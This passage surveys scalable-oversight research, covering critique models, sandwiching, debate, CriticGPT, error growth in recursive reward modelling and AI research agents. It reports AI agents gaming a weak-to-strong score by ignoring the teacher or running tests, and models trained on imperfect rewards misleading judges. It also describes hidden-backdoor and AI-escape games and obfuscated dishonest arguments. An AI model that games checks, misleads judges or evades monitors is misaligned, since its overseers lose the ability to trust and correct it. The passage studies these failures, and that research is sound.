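When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem. They also tried to detect flawed code with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Probes had almost perfectly detected such code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on these programs the probe did little better than chance.

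The models were small, and the study did not test judges with more time or skill. Still, the judges had three to ten minutes, which is more time than goes into much of the feedback that developers collect, and they could consult the passage or run the program.

### Help with finding flaws in summaries

A critique is a written account of flaws in an output, produced to help someone judge it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to critique short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

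Labellers had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, either doing their best or deliberately including a flaw that was hard to spot.

With assistance, labellers found about 50 per cent more flaws, and the only extra time they needed was for writing them down. They found flaws in 78 per cent of the model's summaries, up from 54 per cent, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious.

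To check whether labellers had simply accepted whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to review the critiques. Assisted labellers had found the deliberate flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for unassisted ones, but still missed it more than half the time. The reviewers considered 71 per cent of the assisted critiques valid and 73 per cent of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

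These labellers could have found every flaw on their own, since the task took at most about ten minutes. The assistance made them more thorough, which is easier than helping them judge something beyond their ability.

Finding flaws is also a different task from choosing the better of two answers, and most reward models learn from such choices. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help people make these choices, using the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but those written by the model brought only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. They did not train a summariser on assisted labels, but proposed doing so as a next step towards recursive reward modelling.

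### Flaws that a model can spot but not state

A model may recognise that a summary is bad without being able to write a critique that explains why. A judge then has nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by training the same model to write summaries, to predict whether a summary has a flaw, and to write critiques. They then compared three results:

- **Generation (G):** the average quality of a single summary from the model.
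- **Discrimination (D):** the quality when the model writes two summaries and keeps the one that it predicts is less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** the quality when the model writes two summaries and a critique of each, a person judges how valid and serious the critiques are, and the summary with the less serious flaw is the one to keep.

If D is higher than C, the model's predictions contain information about quality that its critiques leave out. D was higher than C for summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models, so making models larger may not be enough to close it.

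The gap can appear even when the model has not detected a specific flaw. For example, the model might recognise a labeller's writing style and predict a flaw because that labeller often makes mistakes. The gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and a set of reading questions. C has an advantage on easy tasks because a reliable judge checks each critique, while nobody checks the model's predictions.

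Saunders and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that as models got larger, their summaries became harder to fault, but their ability to critique those summaries improved faster. They trained the models only by imitation, and did not know whether the trend would continue if both the summariser and the critic were trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments of Wen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would.

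### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues let people question a model freely instead of giving them critiques. Their experiment was based on sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then assess the result. Bowman and colleagues simplified this by scoring participants against the datasets' existing answers instead of involving experts.

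The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters. It was often wrong, as the participants knew.

| Percentage of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57 | 49 |
| Assistant alone | 57 | 59 |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| Participants with the assistant | 75 | 77 |
| Weighted vote of four assisted participants | 78 | 86 |
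| Published estimates for experts | 90 | 94 |

Participants who used the assistant did better than participants alone or the assistant alone. On the story questions, they often asked the assistant for a quotation containing the answer and then looked it up in the text. On the exam questions, they learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option in a separate conversation so one answer could not influence the next.

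The assistant also made participants more confident, sometimes too confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, and the typical mismatch between confidence and accuracy doubled from 6 to 12 points. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. If a developer used only these answers as training labels, nearly one in five would be wrong.

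Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn what strategies to use. People overseeing a model on an unsolved problem would not have this feedback. Bowman and colleagues also acknowledged that leaving out the strongest participant in each group made it harder to see cases where assistance does not help. They did not use the assisted answers to train a model.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and a model builds it. The users cannot fully specify what they want or check whether the program works properly. An expert who took no part in building the program judges it. This is closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice test, because the user must also work out what to ask for.

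### Debates that did not help readers

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested whether debate-style arguments for competing answers would help readers choose the right one on hard reading questions of the same kind. The arguments didn't help in either of two experiments. In the first, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, people rather than models acted as the debaters, and each side made a single argument. In the second, *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, each side could also respond. Both experiments measured the readers' accuracy, not the effect of training a model on their answers.

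Unlike Bowman and colleagues' participants, these readers could not ask questions. If two arguments sound equally plausible, a reader has to check them against the text, which a reader short of time may not manage. In a related 2021 study cited by Bowman and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that when people could not question an AI system, its simple explanations generally made them trust it too much and made the human-AI team less accurate.

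### A critic trained on deliberately inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from reading questions to a task that OpenAI's labellers did as part of their work, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family. They trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but first had contractors add bugs to most of the code:

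1. A contractor edits a program to add a subtle bug and writes a description of it, as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques and the bug description by quality.
4. A reward model learns from these rankings, and the critic trains on its scores.

A contractor who has just inserted a bug can easily tell whether a critique has found it, but one reviewing unmodified code may not know whether there is a bug to find. Contractors agreed less with each other when they ranked critiques of unmodified code, and critics trained on those rankings were worse.

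For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote critiques without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs, and contractors preferred its critiques more than 80 per cent of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, they preferred model-written critiques in 63 per cent of cases. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that unassisted contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also did not know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. Reviewers with more expertise could probably have beaten CriticGPT.

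The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

where each highlighted passage has a comment on what is wrong with it. Suppose a critique with three highlights scores 5.0 and one with six scores 4.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals are 5.3 and 5.0, so the shorter critique wins. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, they are 5.9 and 6.2, and the longer one wins. The developer can choose a high value if missing a bug is expensive, or a low one if reviewers are wasting time on false alarms. The standard setting produced four highlights on average.

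In the assisted condition, contractors started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as the critic did by itself, but reported fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms, which they could identify by running the code or looking up the documentation.

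CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that unassisted labellers had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, although the critic had trained on code. But McAleese and colleagues used the human rankings only to train the critic, and did not test whether a model trained on assisted reviews would write better code.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

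Developers can also use debate to produce labels directly, with a second model as the judge. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the story being debated, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found little or no benefit when the judge could see all the relevant information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that part of the earlier benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better checking.

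In their own experiment, the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, all with known answers.

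Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases that deserve that verdict it identifies. If 70 per cent of the solutions are correct and a judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 70 per cent. Its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones.

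| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

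In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the policy to produce more like it.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic. In consultancy, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. In debate, the figure fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, because the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. Judges in the successful pairings kept checking in at least 91 per cent of cases.

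In the successful pairings, a single critique was enough, since judges reached the same verdict without the rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second proposer, to match the amount of computing, did not produce the same improvement.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. The developer could therefore have used the critic's verdicts as labels with nearly the same accuracy. A separate judge is more valuable if the critic might be misleading, but no critic in this experiment had been rewarded in training for persuading the judge. The experiment also covered only five pairings, involved no human judges and did not use the labels for training.

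### Why assistance helped in some experiments

The results differ partly because some claims are easier to check than others. A contractor can run a program to confirm a bug, and a labeller can look up a passage to confirm that a summary leaves something out. Bowman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Participants gained 28 points on the story questions, where they could search the text for a quotation, but only 18 on the exam questions, where they could not look anything up. Using the assistant also made their confidence a better guide to their accuracy on the story questions, but a worse one on the exam questions. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

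Being able to check a claim helps only if the judge checks it. The weaker judges in the debate experiment could see the problem and the solution but relied on the critic's account. Wen and colleagues' freelancers also had the passage, but they could not read all of it in three minutes.

The other reason is what the assistant learned to do. CriticGPT earned high scores for finding known bugs, while the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned them for arguments that people, or a stand-in for people, would accept. In the debates with human readers, one side had to argue for the wrong answer. The debate critics of 2026 could agree with the proposer, so they had no need to make up objections to a correct solution.

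Even when trained on known bugs, a critic could still learn to invent convincing complaints, because the contractor can tell whether a critique found the inserted bug but may not be able to tell whether its other complaints are real. The critics' tests also used bugs that people had inserted or that labellers had already found, whereas a policy trained against an assisted judge may learn to make errors that both the judge and the critic miss. Wen and colleagues' models learned to make errors that unassisted judges missed.

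### Experts who can only rule answers out

AI assistance is of limited use when no single person can check the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking each expert only about their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. This judgment is a complementary label, which identifies a wrong answer instead of the right one.

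Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their answer is correct. If the specialist says yes, the developer has an ordinary label; if no, the developer can exclude that answer.

A model's accuracy $A$ can be worked out from how often it avoids the excluded options. A correct answer always avoids the excluded option. A wrong answer is equally likely to be any specialist's choice for exclusion, so it avoids exclusion with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. The share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option is therefore

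$$q = A + (1 - A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

and solving for the accuracy gives

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded one 90 per cent of the time has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2$, or 70 per cent. Calculating this estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to any of the questions.

Complementary labels contain less information, so the developer needs more of them. To estimate accuracy as precisely as with $n$ ordinary labels, the developer needs

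$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$$

complementary ones. At 70 per cent accuracy, this is 3.9 times as many with four options and 12.4 times as many with ten. The two kinds of label can also be combined.

The estimate is sensitive to experts' mistakes. If, in the example above, experts wrongly excluded the right answer in 5 per cent of cases, regardless of how the model answered, the model would avoid the excluded option 87 per cent of the time, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 70 to 61 per cent. The formula multiplies any error in $q$ by $K-1$, so the same rate of mistakes distorts the estimate more when there are more options.

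*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* tests the method on medical and financial questions. Unlike the experiments with critiques and debate, it also uses the weak labels for a form of training. An automatic search tried different designs for an AI agent and chose among them by estimated accuracy, and the agents improved. The search needed only an overall score for each design. A complementary label gives much less information about a single answer, because with four options, a wrong answer still avoids the excluded option two times out of three.

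## Whether errors grow from one level of oversight to the next

The experiments with critiques and debate mostly tested one layer of help for one judge. Recursive reward modelling needs a chain of agents, each learning from judgements that the previous agent helped to make. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether mistakes by agent $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger mistakes by agent $A_k$. If they do, a small fault in the first agent could ruin the fifth, even if each level works almost as well as the one before.

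### An illustrative model

Let $e_k$ be the share of agent $A_k$'s outputs that contain a serious mistake. Suppose that

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + 0.02, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

The 0.02 stands for mistakes that $A_k$ would make even with a flawless assistant, for example because its reward model is imperfect. The factor $a$ is the number of extra mistakes $A_k$ makes for each mistake by its assistant. The three values of $a$ in the table are invented.

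| Level | Error with $a = 0.5$ | Error with $a = 1$ | Error with $a = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% |

With $a = 0.5$, the error settles at 4 per cent as the developer adds levels. With $a = 1.2$, it reaches about 15 per cent by the fifth level and more than 50 per cent by the tenth.

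The value of $a$ depends on how far a mistake spreads and how often somebody catches it. A single wrong report can do a lot of damage, because the reward model generalises from it and training then pushes the policy towards whatever the assistant overlooks. Suppose each mistake in a report causes two in the next agent unless it is caught first, with probability $c$. Then $a = 2(1-c)$. Catching 75 per cent of the mistakes gives $a = 0.5$, and catching 40 per cent gives $a = 1.2$.

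Leike and colleagues wrote that if reward modelling works and the accumulation of errors can be bounded, one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is aligned. With $a = 0.5$, if $A_{k-1}$ errs at most 4 per cent of the time, $A_k$ errs at most $0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4$ per cent of the time, so if this limit holds for the first agent, it holds for all of them. With $a$ at 1 or above, no limit carries over from one level to the next.

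In a real chain, $a$ would change from level to level because the tasks get harder. A developer who measured $a = 0.5$ over the first three levels might still find $a = 1.2$ at the sixth.

### What would catch a mistake

Leike and colleagues suggested reducing errors by using ensembles of agents and by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Both methods work best when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three assistants each miss 10 per cent of the flaws in an output. If they err independently, a majority of them misses only 2.8 per cent. If half of each assistant's misses are flaws that all three overlook, the majority misses about 5.8 per cent, and adding more assistants with the same blind spot cannot bring the figure below 5 per cent.

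Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Some of this agreement may not reflect shared flaws, since one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another and better models may choose it more often. The measure treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't account for this.

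This is a problem for recursive reward modelling, where the assistant and the agent it helps to judge may be copies of the same network. Using models from several developers would help somewhat. But if accurate models converge on the same mistakes, ensembles will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the models improve.

Fresh human checks avoid the problem because they bypass the chain. In the example of the fantasy novelist, the user could read 50 of the novels in full, without any assistants. An error rate of 4 per cent would show up in about two novels, and a rate of 15 per cent in seven or eight. The reading would take 500 hours, on top of the 700 that the assisted training took. This check is impossible for tasks that nobody can judge unaided, which are the tasks for which developers would want the longest chains.

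### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Some mistakes can get past honest and capable assistants. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new way to win, such as being evasive or using ambiguous terms. The rule changes did not stop one tactic, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

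Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says that it has factors, citing a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks some number $X$, and claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which nobody has been able to find. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere.

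Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. But in the physics debates the honest arguments were often long and complicated too, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. If such an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten, the judge finds the false step 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise the judge sees ten sound steps, just as with an honest argument.

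Writing out the whole argument for a judge to check is often impossible. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version that a human can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short. Designers therefore let the debaters split the problem into ever smaller parts and follow a single path down to something a person can judge. A hidden flaw in the argument leads to wrong judgments at this step.

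Barnes and Christiano thought the problem would affect iterated amplification as well as debate, so recursive reward modelling is exposed to it too. An assistant might divide an evaluation into questions that include one it cannot answer, and its wrong answer to that question would look like the other answers. In the illustrative model, nobody catches such mistakes, so $c = 0$ and $a = 2$.

They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, deal with the robust kind. Suppose the final answer can be wrong only if more than 1 per cent of the intermediate judgements are wrong. If the answer is wrong, checking 300 judgements at random exposes at least one error about 95 per cent of the time, however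 many judgements there are. The checker questions a single AI system and restores it to a saved state before each question, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. Unlike debate, the method does not assume that one of two systems is honest.

In a small experiment, Guan and colleagues checked computations containing up to 67 million judgements using a median of about 76 queries. The judgements came from an image classifier for digits, not from people. An average of many ratings is robust in the required sense, but a mathematical proof is not, and neither is a security review where a single vulnerability lets an attacker in.

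### Oversight as a contest between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often an entire chain of overseers would succeed. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini, which tries to get away with something. Every Guard played every Houdini. From the results, each model received two Elo scores, $E_G$ for its skill as a Guard and $E_H$ for its skill as a Houdini. The scores predict the Guard's chance of winning as

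$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard that is 400 points behind should win one game in eleven. The fitting procedure picks the scores that minimise the cross-entropy between predicted and observed win rates, the same kind of loss used to train a reward model on comparisons.

Engels and colleagues then related both scores to each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected the scores to rise in a straight line with ability but stay flat at both extremes, because a very weak model cannot play at all and a very strong one has nothing left to learn. The scores roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. The researchers used four more realistic games to study oversight.

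| Game | What the Guard has to do | Whom general ability helped | Estimated success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models have argued for three rounds | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify, as one of five villagers, a secret killer through discussion | Both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides, the saboteur more | 10.0% |
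| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | The monitor, but hardly the AI system | 9.4% |

More capable saboteurs in Backdoor Code succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

The last column is for a chain that starts with a trusted model and ends with one 400 points higher in general ability. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With more steps, each overseer faces a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose one point of general ability adds one point to both game scores, and let $L$ be the Guard's lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. For a total gap $D$ divided into $n$ equal steps, the chance of success is

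$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - L)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The best number of steps is the $n$ that makes this largest. The equation has no simple solution, so Engels and colleagues tried every $n$ from 1 to 20. The table shows the results for $n = 1$ to $4$, with $D = 400$ and two values of $L$.

| Steps | Success if the Guard leads by 400 points | Success if neither side has a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
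| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

When the game favours the overseer, adding an intermediate model makes oversight more likely to succeed, but a third or fourth step makes it less likely. When the game favours neither side, every additional step makes success less likely. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in this case when the slopes are equal, as they are here.

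The 51.7 per cent figure for debate is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games a random player almost never wins, but the estimated chains fail about nine times in ten. All four estimates also go beyond the data. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 depend on extending the fitted lines and assuming that they do not level off.

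These games were played between models, with no human judge and no training on rewards. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues ran games only for single steps and calculated the results for chains from them, assuming the steps were independent, which would not hold if they shared errors. The calculation also counts one lost game as failure of the whole chain, whereas in recursive reward modelling a later check might still correct an earlier mistake.

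### Whether a critique is easier to judge than an answer

If each level of judgement were easier than the one below it, people could stay in control at the top of a long chain. Xueru Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025, revised January 2026). A first-level critic reads two people's answers and reasoning, then answers the question themselves. A second-level critic reads two such critiques along with the original answers, then also answers. A third-level critic does the same with two second-level critiques.

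The original version of the paper describes three experiments. In the first, 32 graduates filled all the roles on five sets of 64 questions from Chinese examinations, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level. A second-level critique draws on two answers, two critiques and the final judgement, so for a fair comparison Xueru Wen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of majority votes among answers, or among critiques, that took about the same total effort.

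| Percentage correct | One answer | One critique | Second-level critique | Vote of answers, equal effort | Vote of critiques, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service test | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

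The second-level critique scored 12 to 24 points higher than a single answer, mostly because of the additional work. It beat a vote of answers by 1.6 to 8.8 points. Its gain over a vote of critiques was 4 points in mathematics, 2.6 on the puzzles and about one or less elsewhere. One question in 64 is worth 1.6 points, so several of these differences amount to a question or two. A third level, tried on English reading and mathematics, beat the best equal-effort vote by 3.9 and 2.6 points respectively.

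The evidence that the work became easier is stronger. On four of the five tests, second-level critics took less time than people who answered from scratch, and on Chinese reading the average fell from 17.8 to 10.3 minutes. Confidence rose on all five. Xueru Wen and colleagues suggest that at higher levels, people attend less to specific details and more to abstract principles of evaluation, and that earlier critiques give them a structure to build on. They add that people are often better at comparing two things than at judging one alone.

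The second experiment is closer to oversight of AI. People judged answers and critiques from two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on questions where the models did better than the people.

| People's percentage correct | Alone | Judging the model's answers | Judging its critiques | Judging its second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
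| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they were judging. But the extra levels did not help consistently. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four rows, by a few questions in each. For this experiment, the original version compares people with the model's own accuracy rather than with an equal-effort vote, so some of the gain may come from seeing two attempts instead of one.

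In the third experiment, models filled every role and mostly failed to improve on their first answers. On the harder questions, errors usually passed upward when both answers were wrong, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model giving the right answer in its critique only 1.1 per cent of the time. When both were right, it agreed 98.4 per cent of the time. When only one was right, it chose correctly in 55.5 per cent of cases. A critic that repeated every shared answer and chose at random when the two differed would be as accurate as the answers it read, and this model was not much better.

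A nine-billion-parameter Gemma model was more independent at first but became less so at higher levels. When both inputs were wrong, it corrected the error in 13.6 per cent of cases at the first level, 4.8 per cent at the second and 2.7 per cent at the third. Neither model was specially trained as a critic, and both are small by current standards. Still, a chain of critics like these would catch hardly any of the mistakes shared by two copies of a model.

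### Automated researchers on a weak-to-strong task

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one, which stands in for a human supervisor. This tests a single link of the chain, and the student does not have to inherit all of its teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's performance} - \text{teacher's performance}}{\text{student's best possible performance} - \text{teacher's performance}}$$

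A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels scores 1. If performance means the share of correct answers, the same definition in terms of error rates is

$$e_{\text{student}} = (1 - \text{PGR})\,e_{\text{teacher}} + \text{PGR}\,e_{\text{best}}$$

which has the form of the illustrative model with $a = 1 - \text{PGR}$. Suppose the teacher is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the student could get down to 20. A PGR of 0.23 leaves the student at about 35 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 at about 21. One pair of models cannot show whether the next pair would do as well.

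In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to raise this score. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and they could submit each idea to a server that returned its PGR. The student was a Qwen model with four billion parameters, and the teacher was one with half a billion. The study partly tests the 2018 example in which an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper.

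Two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had far more working time than the two people, so the comparison is better evidence of what such a budget can achieve than of either side's skill.

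The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. When predicting whether code was correct, another realised it could run the code against tests and read off the result. Either trick would raise the PGR without showing anything about learning from a weak supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but people could recognise the cheating because the methods were still simple enough to understand.

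The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well to coding, where its PGR of 0.47 was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that this was an early trial of one idea with a simple scoring method, but also that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

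Copies of one model also tended to produce similar ideas. When Anthropic did not give the nine agents different starting points, they soon converged and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

The study left out the recursive part of the 2018 example, in which an AI assistant helps the user review the research. Instead, a server scored the ideas against correct labels, which a developer would not have for a task beyond human judgement. Anthropic expects evaluating ideas to replace producing them as the main bottleneck in such research. It suggests that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many fields, developers could use those methods to train the agents to assess research that cannot be scored automatically. Any flaw in the methods would then carry over to the agents trained with them.
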